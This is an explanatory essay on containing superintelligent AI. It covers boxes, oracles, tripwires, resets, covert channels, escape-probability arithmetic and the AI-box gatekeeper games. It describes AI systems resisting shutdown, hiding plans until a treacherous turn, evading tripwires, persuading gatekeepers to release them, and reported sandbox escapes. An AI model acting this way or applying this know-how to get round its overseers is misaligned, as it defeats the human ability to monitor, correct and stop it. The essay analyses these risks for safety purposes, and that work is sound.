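# Containing Superintelligent AI: Boxes, Overseers and the Proposal of an AI That Contains Other AIs

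## What is AI containment, and why was it proposed?

AI containment means keeping an artificial intelligence from affecting the world except in ways its overseers allow. An overseer is a person, group or another machine that watches the system and can restrict or stop it. The hardware, software and rules that isolate the system make up its box. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) defines containment as the barriers that stop an AI from doing things like falsifying its own tests or breaking into computers on the internet, and treats "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as the same idea.

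Plenty of ordinary software already runs behind barriers, but containing an AI is harder because it might be smarter than the people who built the barriers. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines it as "intelligence of far greater than human levels". In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Containment is mostly a plan for a superintelligence that isn't that docile.

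An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want, even if it has no malice. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. If he is right, making a system smarter does not by itself make its goals better, and anyone unsure of those goals has a reason to limit what the system can reach.

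### The coffee robot

It is less obvious why a machine with a harmless goal would work against its overseers. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the best-known answer to the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun in a public Facebook thread in 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent picks actions to collect as much reward as it can. The agent is a robot that gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it does so, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the reward for coffee is 1 and the chance of shutdown is *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore better whenever *p* is above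 zero, even though nobody gave the robot a drive to survive or gain power.

Avoiding shutdown is an instrumental goal here, one that an agent has reason to pursue because it helps achieve another goal. The same reasoning applies to almost any final goal, since few are easier to reach after shutdown. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, gives the more extreme example of a superintelligence whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It might eliminate humans because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips.

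One of LeCun's several replies was that the drive for self-preservation ends with the task. Once the coffee has arrived, the robot no longer needs to preserve itself, and its owner can turn it off. That is true of the model, but the robot presses the button before the coffee arrives. The reply works better as design advice. A job with a clear end gives a machine less reason to preserve itself than an open-ended one, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example raised by another participant, Elliot Olds.

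LeCun's other main reply was that designers can write safeguards into the objective. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave them out of a super-intelligent machine, and compared the worry to predicting deaths from cars built without brakes. He is right in the toy model. If the objective subtracts a penalty *L* for harming the human, pressing the button yields 1 − *L*. The robot then leaves the button alone whenever *L* is larger than *p*, so a small penalty is enough when the risk of shutdown is small.

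But the penalty covers only what the designers thought of. Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author on the article under discussion, remarked that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Zador meant this as reassurance, but in the model such a robot harms nobody, so it incurs no penalty and still receives the full reward of 1. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. A designer could add a term for forcefields too, but as Richard Mallah objected in the same thread, there are too many such caveats to write in one by one.

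LeCun wanted a way to add new terms to an AI's objective when bad behaviour appeared, much as laws do for people and companies. He did not claim that designers would foresee everything, and he pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook, a capable company, had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which was the mistake LeCun had called stupid.

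Facebook could correct its mistake, of course. Its ranking software had no way of resisting the engineers. A machine that loses coffee by being off may also lose coffee by having its objective rewritten, so it has a similar reason to prevent both. LeCun's repair mechanism therefore needs overseers who can still get at the machine and change it, and preserving that access is one of the things a box is for. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher who moderated the exchange, suspected that much of the quarrel was about tolerance for risk: LeCun and Zador seemed content with a 99.9% chance of fixing misaligned goals, and Russell was not. (LeCun also proposed a second machine, built solely to neutralise a dangerous one. That idea gets its own treatment later.)

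### Limiting abilities and shaping goals

LeCun's safeguards shape what a machine wants, while a box limits what it can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this distinction central to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called the two approaches "motivation selection" and "capability control". The EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, defines capability control by the same distinction. *Superintelligence 13*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, lists boxing as one form of capability control, along with rewards for cooperation, deliberate limits on an AI's faculties or information, and tripwires that shut the system down if it crosses some boundary.

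According to *Superintelligence 20*, from the same guide, Bostrom saw capability control of this kind as a short-term measure and thought people would at some point want to select the motivations of their AIs. The most obvious reason is that containment has to get stronger as the AI gets smarter, whereas an AI that really shares its overseers' goals has no motive to test its containment.

*Superintelligence 13* also gives a competitive reason to treat containment as temporary. A box stalls a superintelligence without making it safe to use at full capacity, and meanwhile somebody less careful can build an unconstrained one that overtakes it. On this view containment, like slowing down AI research, only gives people more time to find a better solution. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a well-contained AI might be nearly as useful as a free one with good goals, or might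 at least help people reach a more stable position.

Babcock and colleagues see a practical need for containment even if an AI's goals are what matter in the end. They would like to see AIs that learn what humans value and are corrigible, meaning that they help their makers find and fix their faults, or at least do not resist. A system with both properties would not need containing. But judging from experience with software, they think developers are very unlikely to get this right on the first try, and a box would limit the harm from their mistakes.

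This seems to be the strongest case for containment, and it requires much less of the box than permanent imprisonment would. But it assumes that the tests are informative. A misaligned AI has an instrumental reason to look safe until it is out, so good behaviour in the box is weak evidence of safety by itself.

### From Lampson to Bostrom

Computer scientists were studying how to confine programs before superintelligence was a serious worry. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973), a computer scientist at Xerox, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that it passed nothing back to the program's owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three classes. A program could leave data in storage that an outsider can read. It could hide a message in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. Or it could use a "covert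 channel", his term for something never intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

Lampson's rule that a confined program must make no calls on any other program would stop every leak, but he thought it "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. As a more workable alternative, he proposed letting the customer dictate everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Where that was too burdensome, the customer could accept some leakage and cap its rate. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

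Much of this carries over to AI, with the large exception that a superintelligence might use its caller to escape. Lampson wanted to stop a program from communicating with anyone except its caller. He had no reason to worry about what it told the caller, because the rules were there to protect the caller.

The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge saw this twenty years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could hold superhuman machines under rules or physical confinement, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge had little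 doubt that within a few such years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The thought experiment doesn't settle anything about real machines, but it shifted attention from the physical barriers to what a confined machine might say to the people holding it.

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned that conversation into a game. He had been arguing with people who said they could always just refuse to let an AI out. He played the AI over text chat, and his opponent played the gatekeeper, the human overseer who talks with a boxed AI and can release it. He played Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, for at least two hours each time, and agreed to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in. The rules he wrote down after the second game let gatekeepers resist by any means, including flat refusal, as long as they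 kept talking. The AI player could not offer them anything real in return for release, and neither side could reveal what they had said.

According to Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Yudkowsky eventually played five such games and Justin Corwin played 26, and both often talked their way out, though not always. Yudkowsky called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems fair, since the transcripts were secret and his opponents had come to him. But the games do undercut the confidence of people who say they could never change their minds.

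Chalmers wanted to prevent any conversation between the AI and people. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of one of his talks, describes his proposal to create AI inside simulated worlds, allow no exits and no outside input, and go slowly. He presented this as the safest path to superintelligence. By the time he published the argument in 2010, he was more pessimistic. He reasoned that a simulation from which nothing leaks is pointless, because people have to observe it to learn anything, and observing it is a leak. Information also leaks inwards, since a clever enough inhabitant might infer things about its designers from the design of its world. He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly manage it. He still recommended virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems, because they would be safer there than with bodies in our world.

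Bostrom's book was published four years after that paper. The main doubts about boxes had already been published by then, and his contribution was largely to place boxing within a wider set of controls and to say which of them people could rely on in the long run.

### Testing, permanent use and recapture

People who disagree about containment are often talking about different jobs.

One purpose of containment is to hold an AI while its makers find out what it is like. Babcock and colleagues want to use it this way, and Chalmers still thought this feasible for early systems. The box has to last only until the tests are finished, and the makers can begin with systems no smarter than themselves. But the box must protect the tests as well as the outside world. Babcock and colleagues point out that disconnecting the machine from the internet doesn't stop it from tampering with the monitoring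 equipment or the results.

Keeping a superintelligence boxed for good while putting it to work, as Drexler hoped, is much harder. The usual version is an oracle, a boxed AI that may only answer questions. Its barriers have to hold for as long as anybody wants answers, with output reaching people the whole time. Everyone else who owns such a machine also has to be equally careful. A political scientist in the discussion under *Superintelligence 13* complained that the other participants kept writing "we", as though rival states and competing security agencies would all take the same precautions. Vinge had a similar worry about rules built into a machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous model.

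Vinge's and Chalmers's arguments count most against this permanent arrangement. Babcock and colleagues agree that containment is not a long-term solution. They propose building containers for testing, which is consistent with that view. But it is a mistake to treat a box's success in a month of tests as evidence that it would hold a much smarter system for decades.

The last job is to find and stop an AI that has escaped its box. Critics who dismiss worries about superintelligent AI often have this case in mind when they say that people could simply pull the plug. The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, suggested shutting down the power station that supplies the AI if necessary. That is a reasonable plan for a machine in a known building, but a much weaker one against software that has copied itself elsewhere. Bostrom asks in reply where one would find the off switch for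 the internet, which isn't even trying to stay on. He expects an escaped superintelligence to anticipate attempts to shut it down and take precautions. Recapture also requires different tools from the other two jobs, because the overseers no longer control the hardware and first have to find out where the system is running.

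## How would a box work, and what would it cost?

While the overseers still control the hardware, they can put several barriers between an AI and the world, so that if one has a gap, another may still hold. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives an example of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that such barriers would have to contain, one whose only objective is a high score at Super Mario Brothers. An AGI is an AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking.

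Human players have found bugs in that game that let them run their own code, which is enough to set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number its memory can hold. An AGI that explored the game thoroughly could find the same bugs, and it would treat them like any other feature of the game. If the program running the game can store a larger number, the AGI has a reason to look for flaws in that program too, and it could end up running its own code on the server. There it might discover the internet and many other games of Mario whose scores could be higher.

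### Walls, tripwires and resets

The crudest layer is physical isolation. Overseers can keep the computer off every network (an "air gap"), give the AI no machinery to operate and shield the room against radio signals. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a fuller paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, goes as far as suggesting a concrete bunker with explosives around the cage. It favours "dumb" precautions over sophisticated ones because an AI might hack an advanced lock but can't break down a wall without limbs. An air gap is more complicated than a wall, though. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may connect the machine to something just to get round a technical problem, and that a computer gives off radio signals, which an AI could vary by changing how it computes.

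Inside the room, software limits what the AI can touch. A sandbox lets a program use only the files and functions on an approved list, and a virtual machine gives it a simulated computer to run on. Either would keep the Mario player away from the server, as long as the barrier itself had no exploitable bugs. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They thought engineers could probably fix all the flaws that are easy enough for humans to find, but saw no reason to expect the repaired software to withstand something smarter than humans. In 2025, James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed a combination of software and hardware specifically for isolating dangerous models.

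Since any of these barriers may fail, overseers also need to see what is happening inside the box. They have to keep logs where the AI can't alter them, and a programmer who inspects the AI's state has to see the real computation, not a version prepared for inspection. Tripwires halt the system automatically. Some would check how the program is running, for example whether it has modified itself. Others would check its thoughts for signs of trouble, such as a plan to deceive its developers. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues didn't think anyone could design tripwires of this second kind yet, because nobody knew what algorithms a real AGI would use.

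An AI that can read its own tripwires can work out how to avoid them, so it must be unable to see them or tamper with them. Tripwires can also fail because developers switch them off after too many false alarms. A related method is to leave something valuable where the AI has been told not to go and see whether it goes there. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates this method as important early in development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise such an obvious trap.

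After each test, a secure reset returns the hardware to its original state, removing anything the AI has stored for later use. For this to work, the AI must never be able to rewrite firmware, the low-level software built into a computer's components. Resets and tripwires are more effective together. An AI that could retry and remember what it learned would probably get through a flawed barrier eventually. If a tripwire ends the run after each failed attempt and a reset wipes the AI's progress, it has to get through every barrier in a single attempt.

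Experiments that share hardware must also be unable to signal to one another. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), the head of Microsoft AI, describes a 2026 case in which this isolation failed and about 1,200 AI agents in supposedly sealed containers set up a shared message board.

### Oracles and the size of an answer

Every layer so far has a deliberate opening, because the overseers want something from the AI. An oracle keeps that opening as small as possible by communicating with people only through text.

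*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that a safe oracle is much easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an independent AI different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately. Designers would therefore have far less to specify. This seems right up to a point, but an open question usually has many accurate answers, and whoever chooses among them can steer the person who asked.

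An oracle influences people through its answers, since they ask questions to help them decide what to do. The best-known worry is that it might persuade a gatekeeper to release it. Without leaving the box, it might also supply a brilliant invention with a flaw nobody can detect, or become so important to the economy that people no longer dare to turn it off.

One response is to limit how much the oracle can say. With *k* yes-or-no answers, it can produce 2^*k* outputs. Ten answers allow 1,024, few enough for overseers to decide beforehand what they would do in response to each one. If none of these plans is dangerous, the oracle can't cause anything dangerous through its answers, however intelligent it is.

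The number of possible outputs soon becomes unmanageable. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow 1,048,576 outputs. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests permitting "undetermined" as a third reply, which raises the total for ten answers from 1,024 to 59,049. A probability given to three figures has roughly a thousand possible values, so it carries about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. Nobody could check a page of text this way. Even if each of its 3,000 characters had only two possible values, the page would allow 2^3000 outputs, a number with 904 digits.

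These totals also leave out anything the oracle can vary besides its words. Suppose it can delay each reply by any of eight lengths of time that an observer can distinguish. Each reply then has 16 possible forms instead of two, and ten replies allow about 1.1 trillion outputs. The timing of replies is one of Lampson's covert channels, and the obvious remedy is to release every reply on a fixed schedule.

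The number of outputs doesn't measure how much harm each one could do. A single "yes" when the oracle is asked whether a new drug is safe could do enormous harm if the overseers then gave the drug to everybody. Protection comes from having a harmless plan for every possible answer, but people who trust the oracle more than their own judgement will find it hard to tell which plans are harmless.

Overseers could allow longer answers and check a sample of them. Under the scheme in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, they ask only questions that people could solve given enough time, then exhaustively test perhaps a thousand answers picked at random. They pick the sample only after the oracle has answered, so it can't treat the test questions differently. If all thousand answers are right, the oracle's error rate is probably below 0.3%, since an oracle with that error rate would pass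 only about one time in twenty.

Checking a random sample of answers gives good evidence about ordinary mistakes but poor protection against an oracle that lies only once, on the answer that matters. If it lies once in 100,000 answers, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including the lie. The scheme also rules out questions that are entirely beyond people, which are a large part of the reason for wanting a superintelligence.

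### Light and heavy containment

Boxes could range from a perfectly leakproof one, which Chalmers points out would be pointless even if somebody could build it, to one with so few restrictions that it hardly gets in the way. Babcock and colleagues divide this range into light, medium and heavy containment according to how much each burdens the developers.

Light containment, such as firewalls, sandboxes and virtual machines, is about as much trouble as adopting a new software library. Medium containment involves noticeable compromises, such as specialised hardware or an outside team that supervises the AI in real time and runs drills. Heavy containment severely limits the AI's usefulness. Babcock and colleagues' examples are allowing it only a few yes-or-no answers, running it entirely in encrypted form, and putting its data centre somewhere very hard to reach.

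They doubted that light containment would be enough for a superintelligence. Light containment is mainly useful for stopping an AGI from escaping before its makers notice they have built one. They also thought a developer in a race would reject heavy containment because it would mean falling behind. Competing developers with the most dangerous systems are therefore likely to settle for something in between.

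Inconvenience can also weaken a box directly, if a frustrated researcher disables part of it to get work done. A box can hinder safety research too. Keeping books on psychology and details about the staff away from an AI that might try to manipulate people is sensible, but an AI that is supposed to learn what humans value has to study humans, and much of what it learns would be useful for manipulation. Babcock and colleagues recognised this conflict and expected that it would force developers to rely less on hiding information.

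Even if a box is used only for testing, as Babcock and colleagues proposed in 2016, developers have to choose how strong to make it before they know how capable the AI inside is. Babcock and colleagues point out that the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves".

### A reactor with more than 50 safeguards

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem, since they want the heat from a chain reaction without letting the reaction run away. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) models a box with four levels of defence on a nuclear power plant. A plant relies on a safe basic design, then detectors and control rods, then a concrete shell, and finally an exclusion zone around the site. The equivalents for AI are a fail-safe design, limits on its abilities with circuit breakers to enforce them, isolation from the outside world, and measures to stop an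 AI that has escaped.

Turchin collected more than 50 separate measures and concluded that together they could give a relatively high probability of containing a human-level AI, but might not be enough for a superintelligence. Simple arithmetic shows why the two cases could differ. If each of 50 measures stops only one escape attempt in ten, and their failures are independent, about 0.5% of attempts get past them all. But a system that can find flaws its designers missed may beat many of the measures for the same reason. Their failures are then no longer independent, and adding more measures helps much less.

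For this reason Turchin puts most of the effort into stopping an AI from becoming superintelligent. He thinks a boxed AI would struggle to improve itself in secret, because it would need a method that it could invent before becoming superintelligent and that wouldn't be visible from outside the box. For instance, building a complete model of itself would more than double the computation it uses, and a monitor could notice the increase.

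His detectors look for a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for the point at which an apparently cooperative AI starts to work against its owners. An AI can't conceal a thought before it has decided to conceal it, so there should be a moment when the decision is visible. That moment could be as short as a millisecond, and people could see it only if they could read the AI's thoughts. An AI might also know about the controls on it, unlike the neutrons that control rods absorb in a reactor.

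Some disasters wouldn't involve a treacherous turn, so a detector would have no hidden plan to find. Turchin gives the example of an AI that is told to remove all spherical objects from a room and cuts off the head of somebody standing there.

He also suggests using the AI as little as possible. A self-driving car makes so many decisions that perhaps only one in 3 billion can be a fatal error. An oracle might have to answer only 1,000 important questions. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. With 10,000 questions, it falls to about 37%.

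This works if the risk per answer is low and constant, but Turchin says the risk rises with intelligence. He guesses that an oracle with an IQ of 100 could run a billion times without being able to take over the world, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once, though this stretches the IQ scale well beyond its proper use. He hopes there is a threshold somewhere in between, below which an AI is useful but can't break out of its container. Nobody knows where that threshold is, and it would depend on the AI's particular skills and knowledge as well as its general ability.

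Counting how often an oracle is used can also understate how much information it releases. Turchin suggests asking an oracle to write the code for a narrower AI that searches for life-extending drugs, which requires running the oracle only once. But the program would be a very long answer. By the arithmetic for oracles, it could take far more forms than anyone could check in advance, and the overseers would be running it outside the box.

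### Should containment come first?

Suleyman is probably the most prominent of those who want developers to solve containment before alignment, the task of giving an AI the right goals. He has at times used "containment" very broadly. In a conversation with Marketplace (2023) about his book *The Coming Wave*, he described containment as always being able to slow a technology down or perhaps stop it completely, which could include laws and treaties as well as sealed computers.

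Two years later, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asked how people would contain, "let alone align", a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He argued that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to help do both, forever. Nobody he had met had a reassuring answer. In January 2026, he urged AI companies to prioritise containment before pursuing full alignment, as LatestLY reported.

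There is a decent argument for that order. Engineers can inspect a cable or measure the capacity of an output channel, but they have no comparably reliable way to inspect an AI's goals. Partial success may also be more useful with containment. A box that only delays an escape still gives people time, whereas an AI with almost the right goals and complete freedom could do terrible damage. Overseers can also improve a box bit by bit, for example by ensuring that the people who talk to the AI have no means of releasing it. These arguments are most convincing for systems near the human level, because a superintelligence might quickly get through a small gap that would hold up a human-level AI for years.

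Suleyman's own answer in 2025 was mainly to build a different kind of superintelligence rather than a stronger box. He wanted systems with limited autonomy that specialise in fields such as medicine and energy, which he expected to be easier to contain and align. His main example was a Microsoft diagnostic system that reached 85% on a series of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. This looks like a sensible way to reduce the trade-off, since such a system can be very useful without being free to email people or run other software. But in the same essay he also looks forward to everyone who wants one having a personal AI companion to help with daily life and work, which would be much harder to keep in a box.

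The companion shows why companies might resist containment even if they believe in it. An AI that can search the web, work with a customer's files and run its own code is worth more to most customers than an isolated one that can only answer questions. A company that seals its models off therefore gives an advantage to any rival that doesn't. Suleyman concedes that less safe models may be able to develop faster and operate more freely. Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft's AI Conscience* describes critics who doubt that safety pledges can survive this competition while Microsoft has to justify huge investments to its shareholders.

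Common rules would ease the competitive pressure, much as they stop one nuclear operator from undercutting another by leaving out concrete containment. A company's own principles can't do that. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a 37-page draft code of conduct on keeping humans in control of superintelligence. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide model development from 2027.

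OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for something closer to Turchin's threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI labs to agree on limits to how smart a superintelligence can get, with safeguards in place before each step up. Labs that accepted such limits would not need as strong a box. But someone would still have to find out how smart each new system was, and would need a box strong enough to hold it during testing.

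## Why might a smarter system defeat its container?

A box used for testing has to hold a system whose abilities nobody has measured yet. The main reason to doubt that it could hold a superintelligence is the intelligence gap, the difference in ability between an AI and its overseers. Writers put the argument in different ways, but most versions rest on four premises:

1. Every box has flaws that its builders don't know about.
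2. A system smarter than the builders will find more of those flaws than they did.
3. One usable flaw is enough for an escape.
4. Overseers can't block every dangerous move in advance, because they can't list moves they cannot conceive.

If all of these are true, a much smarter system with a reason to leave and enough chances to try will probably get out.

Experience with software suggests that boxes usually have hidden flaws. Babcock and colleagues found recent critical flaws in every major product they checked. An AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to escape. In 2026, as a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten recounted, one got out of a supposedly secure sandbox, reached the open internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But it would be too strong to say that every box has hidden flaws. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody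 can fully control advanced AI, but he accepts that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code. A box simple enough to check in the same way might have no flaws in its software, though its hardware might still have some.

The claim that smarter systems find more flaws is also empirical, and very plausible, since expert testers find things that beginners miss. But even a very intelligent system can't find a flaw that isn't there, and researchers should measure how much a given gap in intelligence matters, using weaker overseers, rather than assume it. Whether one flaw is enough for escape depends on how many barriers the box has.

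The claim that a smarter system could make moves people can't conceive of rests partly on logic. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it did by making the predicted moves. If the gap in ability is wide enough, people might not recognise a good move even when they see it. Someone in the 11th century would understand cooling a house by running river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the facts that make it work.

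But overseers don't always have to foresee a move to prevent it. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, since the game has so few moves. A box is meant to limit an AI in the same way, by permitting a short list of actions rather than forbidding a long one. Arbital answers that every game and every computer is part of the real world, so the machine may be able to do things that aren't on the list, such as using its own circuits as a radio. That seems right, but it means the fourth premise depends heavily on the first, because moves that nobody can conceive of are dangerous only if the real box permits more than its design does.

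None of this is a proof. Yampolskiy studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could control weaker systems too. He adds that people will get only one chance to do it. Studying the worst case is a sensible way to find out whether anyone can guarantee containment, but it doesn't show how likely a particular box is to fail with a particular AI inside. He also quotes Yudkowsky's point that "impossible" can mean either mathematically proven from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that." The intelligence-gap argument supports only the second, weaker claim, although some researchers think the undecidability of certain questions about programs supports the stronger one.

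### A thousand attempts

A small chance of escape becomes a large one if the AI can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent. The AI stays in the box only if all *n* attempts fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so

P(escape) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a 0.1% chance of escape per attempt (*p*) and 1,000 attempts (*n*), the total chance of escape is about 63%. It passes 50% at the 693rd attempt. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the builders would need to reduce *p* to about 1 in 100,000.

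The total risk depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose that one box in a thousand has a flaw the AI would exploit immediately, and the other 999 have no flaw. If we don't know which kind of box we have, the first attempt still has a 0.1% chance of success. But if it fails, the next 999 attempts will fail too, so the total stays at 0.1%. A real box is probably somewhere between these two cases. An AI that learns from its failures is more likely to escape than either calculation suggests, because *p* rises as it keeps trying.

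The formula also assumes that nobody reacts. Let *d* be the chance that overseers notice a failed attempt and shut the system down for good. If the AI can otherwise try as often as it likes, its chance of ever escaping is

P(escape) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

The table gives the chance of escape within a thousand attempts, with *p* still at 0.1%.

| Chance that overseers notice a failed attempt and stop the system | Chance of escape |
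|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 43% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

Even poor detection greatly reduces the risk. Overseers who catch only one failed attempt in ten cut it from 63% to 1%, which is a good reason to spend money on tripwires and logs as well as walls.

The AI's intelligence affects both numbers. A smarter system is likely to have a higher *p* and to leave fewer traces when it fails. If it knows that one detected failure will end its chances, it can also wait for a good opportunity. Even perfect detection wouldn't help much if the AI's only attempt had a 50% chance of working. The threat of shutdown might deter a system that has something to lose by it, but it wouldn't deter every system, just as some prisoners have tried to escape from camps where capture meant death.

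Overseers also have to keep the system off once they stop it. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will be tempted to fix the hole and restart the model, which gives it another attempt. Everyone else faces the combined risk from all boxes. If a thousand separate boxes each face a single attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one fails is again 63%, no matter how good the detection is.

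### The gatekeeper

Engineers can repair software after a failed attempt, but they can't do much about the person who reads the AI's answers. Yudkowsky's box experiments were about that person. His rules made the game harder for the AI player in one respect, because only a voluntary release counted as a win. The AI player couldn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words, or by persuading them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could have used to escape.

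In other respects, the rules favoured the AI player. The gatekeeper couldn't consult friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper wanted to test the AI's inventions or inspect its source code, the AI player decided the results, on the assumption that a sufficiently advanced AI could fake them. The gatekeeper could still ignore all this and keep saying no. But the game leaves out most of what would make up a real box, and Yudkowsky suggested variants with several gatekeepers for other people to try.

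He won his first three games and lost the last two. The first two were for small sums. Before the other three, people had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out, and he won only one of those three games. That fits the idea that gatekeepers refuse to release the AI when doing so costs them something, though three games are far too few to show it. Bloom and Multicore note that Corwin's games also differed in having no time limit and in that Corwin approached the players himself.

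Later repetitions had equally mixed results. In 2013, Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. He had changed the rules so that gatekeepers could no longer browse the web during the game or answer every message with a single letter. His other posts about the game report three losses. He thought gatekeepers should win by default and called the exceptions a statistical anomaly. The gatekeeper he defeated said that, after some thought, he no longer stood by his decision, but by then a real AI would already have been released. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another release under the standard two-hour rules.

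These results are hard to learn from because the players usually keep the transcripts secret. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them, and forget that the AI player would have tried something else. That is a fair point, but secrecy also hides why the gatekeeper gave in. The gatekeeper might have accepted an argument that a real AI could use. Or they might have decided that a surprising result would get more people to take AI risk seriously, a motive that wouldn't apply to releasing a real AI.

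The players weren't typical either. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, since those were the people whose minds he wanted to change. This selected for confidence, which doesn't necessarily make someone a good gatekeeper. A laboratory could instead choose its gatekeepers for stubbornness, train them and rotate them. Nobody has kept a complete record of the games, so there is no reliable success rate even for the kind of people who like to play.

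The games could understate the risk, because the AI player was only human and had a few hours, whereas a superintelligence might have months and know far more about its gatekeeper. They could also overstate it, because the gatekeeper was only pretending that the world was at stake. At most, the results show that some confident gatekeepers let the AI out after talking to another human, but not how often trained staff would do so.

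### Alice's hands

Yudkowsky no longer relies mainly on persuasion. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. The authors deal with boxes in an online supplement, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*

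Like Chalmers, they see no point in a perfectly sealed box. An AI whose computers were buried under a dozen metres of concrete and never approached would be safe but useless. Every channel that lets an AI do something useful, such as help cure cancer, could also let it do harm.

Suppose the AI is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, who hopes to get new technology from it. If the technology is beyond what humans could invent, Alice will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. By following the AI's instructions, she lets it act in the outside world, even if she has no power to release it and no intention of doing so.

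This is a better argument than the box experiments because it doesn't require a flaw in the box or a weak-willed gatekeeper. Having an expert check each invention before Alice builds it wouldn't help much either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a check to inspecting a machine from an advanced alien race that has a strong incentive to deceive the inspectors.

But they go too far in concluding that letting an AI be useful means losing the safety. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Alice might struggle to work out which two primes multiply to give 8,633, but if the AI replies "89 and 97", she can confirm it with a pencil. She doesn't need to trust the AI or understand how it found them. The same is true of much larger problems, including mathematical proofs that a simple program can verify. A box that let out only answers of this kind could be quite useful and fairly safe. It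 wouldn't provide most of what the builders want, though, because no such check can show that a new drug has no harmful effects ten years later.

The supplement also argues that developers won't use boxes, for commercial reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that laboratories already train AIs on computers connected to the internet, let them run code and give them access to people's email. Companies would have the same reasons to do this even if somebody designed an excellent box.

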